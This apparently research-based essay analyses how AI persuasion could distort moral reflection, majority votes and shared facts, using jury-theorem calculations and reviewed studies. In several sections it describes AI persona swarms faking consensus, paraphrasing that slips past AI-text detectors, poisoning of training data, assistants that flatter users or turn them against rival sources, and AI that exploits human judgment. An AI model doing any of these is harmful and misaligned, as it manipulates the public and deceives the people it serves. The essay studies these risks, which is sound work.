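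Economic interests mattered too. *Structural Transformation and Value Change* (Figueroa and Fouka, 2023) studies about 12,000 petitions that British towns sent to Parliament against slavery and the slave trade between 1788 and 1833. Industrialising areas sent more of them. When Parliament debated abolition in 1833, MPs with manufacturing interests were more likely to take an antislavery position. They had little to lose from abolition, since only one of them had links to slave plantations, compared with 30% of MPs with merchant interests.

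But interests don't explain everything. MPs with noble titles were, if anything, less favourable to abolition than others, though just 7% of them had such links. Industrialists also used more language about harm and fairness, including in speeches on other subjects. Figueroa and Fouka conclude that industrialisation gave more power to people whose values already favoured reform. A society's dominant values can apparently change because different people gain influence, even if few individuals change their minds.

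Argument may still have mattered. HistPhil describes a Britain full of antislavery pamphlets, poems and sermons, along with a sugar boycott. It credits both persistent activists and the resistance of enslaved people. These causes are difficult to separate in hindsight. Pamphlets may have changed public opinion, or people may have written them because opinion was already changing.

Arguments could also matter by persuading a few important people. *Let's not get ahead of ourselves* distinguishes reasoning that changes many people's minds directly from reasoning that persuades a few people, whose views then spread through prestige, law or conformity. Its criticism concerns only the first kind. An AI that talked the young Clarkson into another career would have had almost no effect on average opinion in Britain but might have changed the movement considerably.

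Moral progress may be fragile for another reason. 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that interviewed Brown on its podcast, says he argues that a lasting movement against slavery arose only once in history. If abolition had been inevitable, several independent movements should have appeared. One case can't establish how fragile such movements are, but if they need a rare combination of conditions, AI could prevent one from forming by disrupting any of them.

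Personal contact may reduce prejudice where argument doesn't. Many studies find less prejudice among people who have more contact with other groups, although less prejudiced people may also seek more contact. Anderson (2014) argues in *The Quest for Free Labor* that people improve moral principles by testing them in practice, and that they are more likely to correct their biases when everyone affected can take part. After slavery ended in Haiti, Jamaica and the United States, freed people's struggles over the terms of their work helped shape what others understood by freedom. This is a problem for Christiano's idea of reflecting in isolation, because isolation that protects people from manipulators also cuts them off from those whose objections might correct a moral mistake.

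### Could AI improve moral reflection?

AI seems most likely to help with the factual beliefs behind moral views. Some people accept cruelty because they have false beliefs about its victims or have never seen what happens to them. Abolitionists widely copied a diagram of the slave ship *Brookes* with 454 people packed into its hold. The diagram showed people what, according to Brown, they already knew but did not want to think about. A chatbot could answer questions about a factory farm in similar detail, and conversations with AI have already talked people out of some false beliefs. It could also make the best case against someone's opinion if they asked. But access to information doesn't guarantee learning. *Let's not get ahead of ourselves* notes that average scientific knowledge has barely changed in three decades of internet use.

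The philosopher William MacAskill proposes preparing AI systems to work on problems such as persuasion and AI welfare months earlier than they otherwise would, and making sure that decision-makers listen to the results. A commenter offered another argument for handing philosophical questions to AI, that the humans who would otherwise decide are far from ideal philosophers themselves.

Dai replied that this could backfire badly. So far, people can judge progress on these questions only by their own lights, and exploiting their judgment may be easier for an AI than making real progress. AIs could also give different people very different answers. Dai asked whether anyone knew what Grok was telling Elon Musk about philosophy.

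Dai would prefer to pause AI development for decades. MacAskill also favours slowing down, but expects the first months to help most. If the benefit grows with the logarithm of the time available, going from six months to a year is worth as much as going from ten years to twenty. Dai answered that this changes if several problems all have to be solved. In a formula he invented to illustrate this, the chance of solving one problem rises from 50% with no pause to 75% after ten years and 88% after twenty. The chance of solving four such problems rises from 6% to 32% and then to 59%, so the second decade helps slightly more than the first.

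Dai thinks AI might speed up philosophy more than science, because philosophers don't have to wait for experimental results. But experiments are also how scientists find out they were wrong. The closest thing in ethics may be the practical tests Anderson describes, and AI can't speed those up because people have to live through them.

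## How could changing individual minds distort a group's decision?

How persuasion affects a group's decision depends largely on whether the people it misleads all err in the same direction. If AI persuaders push some voters towards a false belief and others away from it, the mistakes can offset one another in the vote count, leaving the decision unchanged even if many people changed their minds. A slight push on everyone in the same direction isn't offset, so it can reverse the decision even if it changes only a few minds.

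### Condorcet's jury theorem

In 1785 the French mathematician and philosopher Condorcet worked out when a majority is more reliable than its members. His jury theorem concerns a vote between two answers, one of them correct. It assumes that every voter has the same better-than-even chance of being right, and that voters are independent, meaning that one voter's mistake doesn't make another's more likely. Under these conditions, the majority's chance of being right rises towards 100% as the group grows. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* compares the votes to tosses of a coin biased towards the truth. A few tosses can easily land mostly on the wrong side, but over many tosses the right side will almost certainly come up more often.

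Take a town where 1,001 residents vote on whether their old bridge is safe, and each has a 52% chance of being right. On average, about 521 of them vote correctly:

1,001 × 0.52 ≈ 521

The number varies by chance, with a standard deviation of √(1,001 × 0.52 × 0.48) ≈ 16. The majority is wrong only when it drops to 500 or below, which happens about one time in ten. Persuasion can change these odds a great deal or hardly at all:

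| What persuasion does | Accuracy of individual voters | Chance that the majority is right |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 52% | 90% |
| Moves everyone 3 points the wrong way | 49% | 26% |
| Moves half the voters 10 points the right way and half 10 points the wrong way | 62% and 42% | 90% |

The scattered shifts are more than three times as large as the common one, but they don't harm the group's decision because average accuracy stays at 52%. A large group's accuracy depends mostly on that average, which is why some versions of the theorem described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy hold even with many incompetent voters. A study that measured how far people moved but not in which direction would wrongly rate the scattered shifts as more harmful than the common one.

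Adding voters protects a group from random mistakes but amplifies a mistake that everyone tends to make. If each of 10,001 voters has a 52% chance of being right, the majority is almost certain to be right, but if each has a 49% chance, the majority is right only about 2% of the time. Groups also amplify the benefit when a chatbot nudges everyone towards the truth, so whether true arguments have an advantage matters even more for groups than for individuals.

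The 3-point push is so harmful because it lowers voters' chance of being right from above 50% to below it. If that chance had started at 60%, it would still be 57%, and the majority would almost always be right. Small shared errors are therefore dangerous mainly on questions the public finds hard.

### When many voters copy one source

A persuader doesn't have to reach everyone. Karge (2026), in *Bridging Dependence*, uses a model with an "opinion leader", a source that each voter copies with some probability and otherwise ignores. A large majority stays reliable, however bad the leader's judgment, as long as

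probability of copying < *d* ÷ (1 + *d*)

where *d* is the difference between a voter's chance of choosing the right answer and the chance of choosing the wrong one. For the bridge, *d* is 0.52 − 0.48 = 0.04, so the limit is just 3.8%. If 6% of voters copy a source that is wrong, overall accuracy drops to 0.94 × 52% ≈ 49%, as low as if someone had pushed the whole town by 3 points.

A source can do harm even if it is much better informed than the voters. Imagine a chatbot that is right about 80% of such questions, and 6% of voters copy it. When it is right, the majority is right 99.9% of the time, but when it is wrong, the majority is right only 24% of the time:

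0.8 × 99.9% + 0.2 × 24% ≈ 85%

The average voter's accuracy has risen from 52% to nearly 54%, but the group's reliability has fallen from 90% to 85%. Everyone who copies the chatbot is wrong on the same occasions, so their mistakes no longer offset one another.

This copying would be difficult to detect from the votes. Karge shows that if the source is exactly as accurate as the voters, the correlation between any two votes is the square of the probability that a voter copies the source. If that probability is 6%, the correlation is 0.0036, which looks like no correlation.

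Asking a second chatbot may not help much. Five independent advisers, each right 80% of the time, would all be wrong on only about 1 question in 3,000. But AI advisers that make similar errors can be unanimously wrong much more often, as Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026) point out in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, and their agreement looks the same to the user as agreement among independent advisers.

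### Where the theorem stops applying

The jury theorem applies only to questions that have a correct answer before anyone votes, such as whether the bridge can carry a lorry. The question of whether a safer bridge is worth a higher tax may not have one, though the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a standard the society had already agreed on would be enough for the theorem. Elections are harder still, because it is often unclear what question voters are answering. They might be judging which candidate would best promote the public good, or which would best satisfy the citizens' preferences.

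Shared errors can still distort a group's decision when its members' interests differ. Suppose a chatbot tells every commuter that repairs would close the bridge for two years, when they would take two months. Commuters who vote only for their own convenience will then all overestimate how disruptive the repairs would be. If the chatbot instead makes them care less about safety, we can't use the theorem to tell whether the decision got worse. That depends on whether they would still agree with the change in their values after careful reflection.

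The theorem also leaves out conversation. When residents talk before voting, their judgments become less independent, but they learn from one another and usually become more accurate. Shared influences therefore don't always make the group's decision worse. For example, if all 1,001 residents read the same engineer's report, the town is better off for it if the engineer is competent.

### When rival persuaders cancel out

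Campaigns seldom have the public to themselves. If two equally good AI persuaders reach the same voters and argue opposite sides, their effects should roughly cancel, although that merely returns voters to what they thought before. The simplest model is

net shift = (share that A reaches × effect of A's AI) − (share that B reaches × effect of B's AI)

Suppose two sides in an election, A and B, each use an AI that moves the people it talks to by 10 points, but A's reaches 30% of voters and B's reaches 10%. A gains a net 2 points. If both sides switch to an AI that is twice as persuasive, A gains a net 4 points. The side that reaches more people has an advantage even when both use equally persuasive AI, and that advantage grows as the AI improves for both.

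Organisations with more money can reach more people and perhaps use the best models. Hackenburg and colleagues, whose AI systems beat champion debaters, expect that large companies, campaigns and governments may be the first to benefit. A shortage of skilled people used to limit what such organisations could do, but they could now use AI to replace their professional persuaders in text conversations instead of just giving them better tools.

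Hackenburg and colleagues describe another way power could become concentrated, even if every campaign could afford the same model. The company that supplies the model can decide which positions it will produce arguments for. If both campaigns reach 30% of voters, but the model moves those voters 10 points for one side and 8 for the other, the favoured side gains a net 0.6 points without spending more. Their experiments didn't test these possibilities.

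Some suppliers already make such decisions. GPT-5.2 usually argued against conspiracy theories even when instructed to promote them. Most people would welcome that, but the same control would let a company weaken one side of a dispute about taxes. An imbalance can also arise by accident, as when chatbots supporting right-leaning candidates made more false claims than those supporting left-leaning ones.

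A campaign that notices the difference can switch AI suppliers or run an openly available model on its own computers, so suppliers probably can't control what professional campaigners argue. Suppliers have more power over ordinary users, who ask a chatbot a question without thinking of it as anyone's advocate.

### The marketplace of arguments

Nobody can think of every argument about a difficult question, so people rely on others to supply them. The philosopher Robin McKenna (2025), in *Sophistry on steroids?*, calls this supply the "marketplace of arguments". Newspapers, universities, think tanks and friends in conversation all contribute to it. It works well if people come across a fair sample of the arguments on each side, including the strongest.

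McKenna thinks AI could distort this sample even if it argues no better than people do. Writing an argument and getting it published takes a person time, which limits how much any one group can contribute. AI largely removes that limit. Only a few companies have the money and expertise to build the leading models, so they could come to determine which arguments most people encounter. That would be a problem even if they meant well, because they might be wrong about which conclusions are true.

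A small calculation illustrates the part about quantity. The town's newspaper has published 10 letters in favour of replacing the bridge and 10 against. A resident who reads five at random has a 1.6% chance of seeing only letters in favour. If AI adds 990 letters in favour, all of average quality, that chance rises to 95%. No single letter has to be persuasive enough to beat a good one from the other side, because most readers never see one. (They may also get a false idea of what their neighbours think.)

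McKenna's argument is weak where it moves from building models to controlling arguments. Few organisations can build a leading model, but almost anyone can use one, and the 990 letters may belong to someone other than the company whose model wrote them. Editors also choose what to print, and readers don't choose what to read at random. The argument is stronger when the company that supplies the model also uses it to speak to the public, as it does through its own chatbot.

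For example, in May 2025 Grok inserted claims about South Africa into unrelated conversations. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the chatbot's instructions and promised to publish them in future. Whoever made the change altered the answers of a widely used source at once, without persuading any journalists or editors. In the jury theorem's terms, such a change could lead many voters to share the same error.

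Slanted answers to questions about South Africa itself would have been harder to spot and, judging by the experiments with hidden instructions, probably more persuasive.

Well before this, Summerfield, Argyle and colleagues warned in *How will advanced AI systems impact democracy?* that even weak biases in popular chatbots could shift what a whole population believes. But the research available in 2024 also gave them reasons for doubt, because although models tended to choose progressive and libertarian answers on multiple-choice tests, they usually gave balanced replies when people asked about politics in their own words.

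### An experiment on groups

Most persuasion experiments measure only individuals, so the effect on groups has to be calculated from their results. In *AI Persuasive Framing in Collective Dilemmas*, Møller, Galdeman and colleagues (2026) had 1,283 people play a game in small groups, normally of five. In each of five rounds, every player received 10 tokens and decided how many to pay into a common pool to prevent an imaginary flood. If the pool reached 6 tokens per player, everyone kept the tokens they hadn't paid in. If it fell short, the group had an 80% chance of losing everything for that round. The tokens were worth real money, up to $2.50 over the game.

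In some groups, each player named an amount, talked with an AI for at least 30 seconds, and could then change the amount. The AI encouraged either everyone in the group to give more or everyone to give less. Other groups read a short fixed message in favour of giving more, and control groups chose an amount with neither the AI nor the message.

| Influence on the group | Average contribution | Rounds won out of 5 | Average bonus |
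|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.30 | 3.75 | $0.68 |
| Fixed message | 6.35 | 3.76 | $0.70 |
| Cooperative AI, general | 6.62 | 4.29 | $0.72 |
| Cooperative AI, tailored | 6.57 | 4.20 | $0.71 |
| Selfish AI, general | 5.62 | 2.54 | $0.54 |
| Selfish AI, tailored | 5.41 | 2.04 | $0.49 |

The tailored versions of the AI used each player's answers to a questionnaire about how they preferred to divide money with others. With the tailored selfish AI, players contributed 14% less than in the control groups, but their groups won 46% fewer rounds. Control groups gave only slightly more than the 6 tokens they needed to win, so when every member was persuaded to give a little less, the total often fell below 6. The players also earned less, although the AI had urged them to keep more for themselves.

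The selfish AI's effect lasted through all five rounds, while the cooperative AI's mostly faded after the first. Møller and colleagues worry that selfish behaviour may be easier to establish than cooperation. That may be right, but the selfish AI also suggested larger changes. It typically suggested cutting contributions by 2 or 3 tokens, while the cooperative AI typically suggested adding 1.

The AI also had more room to do harm than good, because groups without any AI already won most rounds. The tailored selfish AI made groups lose 1.71 of the 3.75 rounds they would have won, or 46%. The general cooperative AI helped them win 0.54 of the 1.25 they would have lost, or 43%. By this measure the two were about equally powerful. The difference in how long their effects lasted is more striking. Failure may explain some of it, because players who see the group miss its target have less reason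 to be generous in the next round.

The players were strangers who could not talk to one another, whereas people who face a real flood can agree on a plan and find out who isn't paying. Every member of a group also heard the same advice, so the experiment didn't test whether the effects would cancel out if members used rival AIs that gave opposite advice.

### What is AI persuasion replacing?

Unlike the 1,001 voters in the theorem, real voters are not independent. They share newspapers, schools and a language, and many already get their political arguments from a few parties, broadcasters and online platforms. Any of these can lead voters to make the same mistake, even without AI.

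In *Are AI Chatbots Harmful or Beneficial?*, Tappin, who worked on the persuasion experiments with Hackenburg, asks what people would have encountered without the chatbot. Tappin compares this to testing a drug, which can look effective compared with a placebo but useless compared with the existing treatment. Political advertisements are full of spin and carefully selected facts. A chatbot that misleads people could still be an improvement if it misleads them less than the advertisement it replaces.

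In studies that Tappin reviews, the benefit of using a chatbot depended on what it was compared with. People who used ChatGPT to learn about crime rates and vaccine safety became better informed than people who looked nothing up, but no better informed than people who searched the internet. Compared with reading material by scientific experts, using a chatbot had mixed results and sometimes left people with less accurate beliefs.

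This is a good objection to any study that compares AI with no message at all. But a group's decision depends on whether its sources make the same mistakes, as well as on how accurate each source is. In the town described earlier, 6% of voters copy a source that is right 80% of the time. If those voters divide evenly among six independent newspapers of that quality, the town's majority is right about 97% of the time. If they all switch to one equally accurate chatbot, the figure drops to 85%. If they had all been copying one equally accurate broadcaster, the figure would already have been 85%, and switching to the chatbot would not change it.

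Real newspapers fall between these cases because they often depend on the same news agencies. A comparison between AI and existing persuasion should therefore consider both how many separate sources the AI replaces and how accurate they were.

AI could also spread persuasive power. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that cheap advocacy might help small charities and grassroots campaigners compete with richer opponents. The researchers paid their professional canvassers £140 an hour, which a tenants' association could hardly afford. An AI that persuades better than those canvassers might cost the association very little.

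Whether the tenants gain depends on how many people they can reach. Imagine that a property developer's canvassers reach 30% of voters and move them by 7 points, about what the professionals achieved in the experiments, while the tenants can't afford any. The developer gains 0.3 × 7 = 2.1 points. Then both sides get an AI that moves people by 13 points. If the tenants reach only 5% of voters, the developer's advantage grows:

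(0.30 − 0.05) × 13 ≈ 3.3 points

The tenants are better off than before only if they reach more than about 14% of voters. A local group might manage that by knocking on doors and asking neighbours to try the chatbot, but a small group in a national campaign would find it much harder.

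## Could people lose shared facts even if few are persuaded?

People share a fact only if they accept it and know that others accept it too. AI could therefore weaken shared facts without persuading many people. It could give people a false idea of what others believe, or make them distrust accurate sources along with bad ones. People who use different assistants could also get different answers.

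### Ten messages from one author

People often treat agreement as evidence, and usually they are right to. Suppose ten residents say that the town's old bridge shakes when they cross it, and each is 1.5 times as likely to say so if the bridge is damaged as if it is sound. If their reports are independent, someone who started at even odds should end up at

1.5¹⁰ ≈ 58 to 1

That gives a probability of about 98% that the bridge is damaged. But if one person wrote all ten messages, they count as a single report, and the probability is 60%.

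Manufactured consensus is a false appearance that many independent people hold a view. It misleads people through reasoning that would be correct if the messages really came from many independent people. It can also do harm without changing anyone's opinion of the bridge if residents wrongly conclude that most of the town now rejects the inspection report.

Campaigns have long posted the same text from many accounts, but the identical wording gives them away. In *The persuasive potential of AI-paraphrased information at scale*, Dash, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested whether AI could solve this problem. They collected repeated posts from two American campaigns, one claiming that the 2020 presidential election was stolen and the other that an elite was using the Covid-19 pandemic for profit and power. They then used GPT-3.5 to reword the posts. The 1,200 participants saw exact copies, AI paraphrases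 or control posts. In the first two groups, seven of every ten posts repeated the campaign's message.

The paraphrases hardly changed belief. Compared with the control posts, they raised belief in the exact claim by 0.13 points on a six-point scale (95% range −0.02 to 0.29), and their effects on belief in the campaigns' broader stories were even smaller. But people who saw the paraphrases thought that more of the public agreed with the broad false claim. This perceived agreement rose by 1.7 on the researchers' scale (range 0.2 to 3.2), and the increase was larger among people who knew less about the subject.

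We would expect this pattern if repetition can distort people's picture of others' views without changing their own. The evidence is fairly weak, though, because the researchers tested many outcomes and the lower end of the range is close to zero. The experiment also doesn't show that AI paraphrases work better than plain copies. The copies raised perceived agreement by 1.2, which was not statistically significant, but neither was the difference between that and the 1.7 increase from paraphrases. Participants in both groups recognized that the posts were meant to persuade, rating that intention above 5 out of 6.

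AI had a clearer advantage in avoiding detection. Platforms can find copied posts by searching for nearly identical wording, which paraphrasing removes. Dash and colleagues also tested five programs designed to detect AI writing. On the election posts, the programs' average accuracy ranged from 51% to 64%, compared with 50% for guessing. One correctly labelled 99% of the original posts as human but only 5% of the paraphrases as AI.

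### Coordinated AI personas

A more ambitious operation would give each account a personality and a history. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025; published in Science in 2026) describes networks of AI personas that keep their identities and remember past conversations. The personas pursue a common goal in different words, adjust to people's reactions and need little human supervision. For example, one might complain about potholes for months while another posts recipes, and then both might claim that the bridge inspector takes bribes. By joining groups that usually disagree, the personas could make a claim seem accepted across political lines.

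Older influence operations had little success. Schroeder and colleagues cite research on the Internet Research Agency, a Russian organisation that used fake Twitter accounts around the 2016 US election. 1% of users saw 70% of its content, and the researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. Schroeder and colleagues argue that human operators were expensive and slow to adapt, and that AI removes these limits. But cheaper writing would not have helped much if the extra posts had reached the same 1% of users. AI personas would have to enter communities the earlier accounts never reached and stay there undetected.

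Schroeder and colleagues say the harms are conditional, depending partly on whether platforms reward coordinated messages. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026) distinguishes autonomous networks from sets of personas that people still largely direct. It concludes that the parts needed for fully autonomous networks are emerging, but that nobody has yet shown such networks to be in wide use. The invented journalists in the Iranian operation that OpenAI exposed in October 2026 seem to have been directed largely by people.

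Some manufactured consensus may target machines. Schroeder and colleagues describe the pro-Kremlin "Pravda" network, which duplicates articles across hundreds of websites that are awkward to use and have few human visitors. They infer that its main target is the software that collects training text for language models. If so, a chatbot might repeat the network's claims to people who have never seen its websites.

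The same thing could happen by accident. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (Marchal, Chan and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which an AI writing a market report finds a fictional story on social media about a company's collapse and treats it as news. Other AI systems read the report and repeat the story. A careful investor who checks four sources could then find the story in all of them, even though all four got it from the same piece of fiction.

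### When it makes sense to ignore a good argument

Wei Dai worried that a machine able to argue for any conclusion would make joining a discussion dangerous. Another commenter, Benquo, asked whether most people already live in such a world. People without a trusted way to filter arguments might sensibly ignore sophisticated ones if taking arguments at face value lets others exploit them. They would instead judge whether the speaker seems friendly, using signs of group membership that are hard to fake.

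Probability theory shows when this is reasonable. Hearing a convincing argument for a claim should change the odds that the claim is true as follows:

new odds = old odds × (chance of finding such an argument if the claim is true ÷ chance of finding one if it is false)

Suppose that a resident is 50% sure that the bridge is unsafe, and can't check the details of any argument about it. How much a convincing argument should move her depends on who might have produced it. The figures are invented:

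| Source of the argument | Finds one if the claim is true | Finds one if it is false | She should end up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human advocates | 80% | 20% | 80% sure |
| An AI that argues slightly better for true claims | 95% | 80% | 54% sure |
| An AI that argues equally well for anything | 95% | 95% | 50% sure |

In the last row, she learns nothing from the argument, however good it sounds, so it is reasonable for her to ignore it. But if she can't tell who produced an argument, she will also ignore an honest engineer's warning.

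Scott Alexander has argued that logical debate favours whoever is right, but he has also described reading unorthodox books on ancient history and being convinced by them, then by their critics, and then by the replies to the critics. Reading other unorthodox authors helped, because they were just as persuasive but contradicted one another, so most of them had to be wrong. He calls the resulting refusal to be persuaded by arguments "epistemic learned helplessness", and thinks it is often wise in subjects a person can't judge.

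The refusal makes less sense when an argument contains something that people can check. The calculation considers only how convincing the argument is, but the resident might also learn from it to look under the second beam. If she finds a crack there, it is evidence whether an engineer or a chatbot told her where to look. An AI also doesn't have to argue equally well for every claim. When researchers told GPT-4o to be accurate, it moved people less than half as far towards conspiracy theories as away from them. Someone who knew that a chatbot had been given that instruction would have good reason to listen to it.

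Most people can't know this about a stranger's chatbot, and few can inspect a beam. If they decide whom to trust by group membership instead, as Benquo expected, they may still reach sensible conclusions by trusting sensible people. But each group would then have its own way of learning the facts and would give little weight to evidence from outside.

### The liar's dividend

Evidence can become less convincing in the same way. The law professors Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron used the term "liar's dividend" for the benefit that liars get when the public learns how easily technology can fake evidence. A politician caught on a genuine recording can call it a fake, and more people will believe him. Chesney and Citron were concerned with fabricated video and audio, but the same reasoning applies to documents.

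Suppose that residents think there is a 10% chance that the mayor takes bribes, and then incriminating emails appear. Such emails come to light for half of corrupt mayors. When forgery is difficult, they also appear for 1 in 200 honest ones, which makes them 100 times as likely if the mayor is corrupt:

(1 ÷ 9) × 100 ≈ 11 to 1, or about 92%

If forgery becomes so easy that 1 in 10 honest mayors face such emails, they are only five times as likely if the mayor is corrupt:

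(1 ÷ 9) × 5 ≈ 0.56 to 1, or about 36%

A corrupt mayor benefits from this change without forging anything. Forgeries don't have to be common, as long as people think they are. Warnings that exaggerate how often AI deceives people might therefore help liars.

Schroeder and colleagues suggest that some propagandists may welcome exposure, because the discovery of a fake campaign can cause as much confusion as the campaign. Opponents could also accuse real people of being bots. This may be true, but it makes an operation's success hard to judge, because the operation would count as a success whether or not people believed its claims. The idea is useful only if researchers measure whether exposure reduces trust in genuine sources.

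### Has AI lowered trust in accurate sources?

Schroeder and colleagues expect trust in platforms and other users to fall further as people realise how much online text AI may have written. They say people are already moving to private groups, but give no measurements linking a loss of trust to AI. They also say that trust in the media, science and government had declined before AI-generated text became common, so a continuing decline would not by itself show that AI was responsible.

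There is better evidence that people can come to distrust accurate material when something makes them suspicious of it. Voters trusted political videos less when the videos carried AI disclaimers, although some of the videos were real, and an honest chatbot became less persuasive when people thought it was biased. Both results fit the liar's dividend, since a label or an accusation reduced the influence of something that may have been accurate. But the results are limited to those videos and that chatbot, and don't show that people came to trust newspapers or election officials less.

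The long experiment with hidden instructions suggests otherwise, since people noticed some bias in their chatbot but trusted it no less. People can suspect a source of bias and still keep using it. But this experiment tested trust in the persuader, whereas the worry is about trust in everyone else.

A general fall in trust would not necessarily be bad. Suppose people believe 80% of accurate reports and 40% of false ones. If AI makes them more cautious and they now believe 60% and 20%, people are still as good at telling the two apart, although they miss more true information. If belief in accurate reports instead falls to 50% while belief in false ones stays at 40%, people have lost most of their ability to tell them apart. Researchers could not distinguish these outcomes with a survey that measures only how much people trust the news.

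AI-written text will also become harder to avoid. Marchal and colleagues cite an estimate that about 9% of US news articles are partly or wholly AI-generated. Such articles can be accurate, so readers who reject anything that seems machine-written would reject some good reporting too.

### An assistant for every camp

People might also keep trusting their sources completely but no longer share any. A fictional scenario set in 2028 shows how AI could cause this. Supporters of Donald Trump use one assistant, the far left uses another, and people in the middle use a third. Tests show that a fourth is the most accurate, but it is slow, expensive and unpleasant to talk to. It also reaches conclusions that many people dislike, and one of its rivals becomes very good at persuading users to distrust it.

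In the scenario, people let their assistants bet against one another for them. The accurate assistant wins at first, but its advantage shrinks. The bets improve people's short-term decisions because mistakes cost money. On other questions the assistants increasingly disagree, and some get better at keeping their users from ever leaving. They compete hardest for people who haven't yet chosen a side, who are easier to win over than loyal users. Eventually most people have permanently settled on an assistant, a condition known as epistemic lock-in.

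The most plausible part of the story is the split between everyday questions and questions about politics or history. Users will leave an assistant that gets everyday questions wrong, but they may never find out that it is wrong about politics or history, which is the danger Beth Barnes saw in reliable assistants. The least certain part is whether people would choose an assistant by its politics at all. Most requests to chatbots have nothing to do with politics, and someone who wants help with a spreadsheet has little reason to accept a worse assistant because it shares their views.

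Even people who use the same assistant could end up with different information, because it could learn each user's preferences and adapt to them. Marchal and colleagues warn that a highly personalised assistant may give people only the shortest route to an answer, or leave out information it predicts they will find distressing or irrelevant. People who search the web sometimes come across opposing views by accident, but an efficient assistant may prevent this. If the assistant also flatters its users, two neighbours could ask the same chatbot about the bridge and end up disagreeing more than before.

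Some people who expect very rapid AI progress fear that even good tools would not reunite the camps. Systems that let users add corrections to one another's posts work only if those users roughly agree on what counts as evidence. AI forecasters could earn trust by making accurate predictions, but that would take time, and some people might dismiss even a perfect record as a trick by the elite. A critic replied that people can still examine a source's reasoning and tell others if it is nonsense. The reply is convincing for people who are willing to look, but those who hear only from their own group may never learn what the others found.

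### The same answers for everyone

AI could also make people's views more alike, a danger Marchal and colleagues discuss alongside separation. If most people rely on assistants trained on similar data for similar goals, those assistants may frame problems and weigh evidence in similar ways. People could then stop encountering unusual knowledge and minority traditions. The town would share more facts but also more mistakes, and shared mistakes make a majority vote unreliable in the jury theorem.

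This is an argument about how the technology might affect people, and Marchal and colleagues don't measure whether opinions have converged. They cite research indicating that language models have begun to influence the words people choose. That shows some common influence, but it doesn't show that opinions are converging, because people can use the same words to defend opposite views.

Research on how groups form categories offers indirect support. *Artificial Intelligence and the New Science of Culture* (Guilbeault, Srinivasa Desikan and Evans, 2026) describes experiments in which large groups had to invent categories for unfamiliar things. Separate groups ended up with very similar systems, although their members' preferences varied a great deal. Apparently, a weak bias that many people share can strongly affect what a large group settles on. If popular assistants give everyone the same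 slight push, they could therefore affect a whole culture more than they affect any one user. But the biases in these experiments came from human minds, so we can only guess whether a push from AI would act in the same way.

It is also unclear how similar the assistants are. Frontier models differ a good deal in whether they will promote conspiracy theories, for example, but they may agree much more closely on ordinary factual questions. Whether assistants drive people's beliefs apart or make them more alike could then depend on the subject. People might get nearly identical answers about medicine and very different ones about immigration.

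### How the outcomes would show up in data

Manufactured consensus would appear as a gap between what people think and what they believe others think. A survey could ask residents whether they accept the inspection report and what share of the town they think accepts it. If 70% accept it throughout but the average guess falls from 65% to 40%, agreement hasn't changed, but residents have become less aware of it. Distrust would appear as a weaker response to good evidence. If researchers showed residents a genuine inspection report every year, it would change fewer minds each time, and residents would find it harder to tell from a forged one.

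Separation and sameness are easy to confuse if researchers look only at the overall range of opinion. Suppose that two equally large camps estimate the chance that the bridge is unsafe, from 0 to 100. The overall variation in their answers has two parts:

total variance = variance within the camps + variance between the camps' averages

(Variance is the square of the standard deviation.) Some invented numbers show how differently the two parts can behave:

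| Situation | Average in each camp | Standard deviation within each camp | Overall standard deviation | Share of variance between the camps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 45 and 55 | 20 | 20.6 | 6% |
| Separation | 30 and 70 | 10 | 22.4 | 80% |
| Sameness | 49 and 51 | 10 | 10.0 | 1% |

Separation barely changes the overall standard deviation, because each camp becomes more uniform while the camps move apart. Researchers who reported only this figure would miss the separation. Those who studied only one camp would find its members becoming more alike whether the whole population was separating or becoming the same, and might mistake separation for sameness. Researchers would also need to know which sources people used, since the camps could move apart for reasons unrelated to AI.

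### How 272 experts rated the risk

In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) ran a three-round Delphi study with 272 specialists in AI risk between September and November 2025. In a Delphi study, experts answer questions anonymously, see the whole group's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. The experts considered 24 risks, including the "loss of consensus reality".

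When the experts named the three risks that concerned them most over the next five years, 21.6% included loss of consensus reality. If they had picked at random, each risk would have received 12.5%. The most common choice, weapons and cyberattacks, reached only 26.8%, so the experts' concerns were widely spread. Each expert also rated the severity of the risks they knew about. False or misleading information was among the top five in severity, but loss of consensus reality was not.

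Saeri and colleagues defined the risk behind these figures as highly personalised AI misinformation that creates "filter bubbles" and undermines shared reality. That definition covers people splitting into groups with different beliefs, but it leaves out the liar's dividend and hardly fits a case where everyone holds the same false belief. Large-scale disinformation and influence was a separate item, which 22.1% of experts chose. An expert worried about fake crowds might have chosen either item or both, so the share of experts who chose at least one could be between 22.1% and 43.7%.

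The experts' views were far apart. One wrote that without consensus reality "you can't have functioning markets, democracies, or international law". Another, commenting on false information, thought there was a limit to the additional harm it could do, because people already know little and pick up errors from mainstream sources such as television.

Ratings like these show what specialists think deserves attention, but they can't show that people are losing shared facts, and they are weak evidence about how likely that is. Saeri and colleagues point out that the participants were not forecasters with a record of accurate predictions, that people who volunteer for such surveys may be unusually worried, and that specialists often give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than skilled forecasters do. The panel gave each of the 24 risks at least a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030,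 even if governments and companies took sensible precautions. Some of the harms that the scale counts as catastrophes would also be hard to confirm afterwards, such as a global breakdown of truth and trust, though others, such as more than a million deaths, could be counted.

### Was there ever a shared reality?

Sceptics can object that the worry assumes a past agreement on facts that never existed. People disagreed about basic facts long before chatbots, and some historians blame the printing press for helping to cause Europe's religious wars. Schroeder and colleagues accept much of this. They describe a public sphere already strained by decades of technological change, in which domestic politicians are major sources of disinformation. In their account, even broadcasting gave politicians a convenient tool for mass persuasion, because large audiences heard the same few voices. Much of what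 those audiences shared may have been the same limited selection of facts or the same mistaken beliefs.

Societies also function despite much disagreement. Someone who thinks the Earth is a few thousand years old can be a good neighbour and a safe driver. False beliefs are easiest to hold when they don't affect the believer's own life. Almost everyone agrees on which side of the road to drive on, because a mistake could kill them, and AI is unlikely to undermine that kind of agreement.

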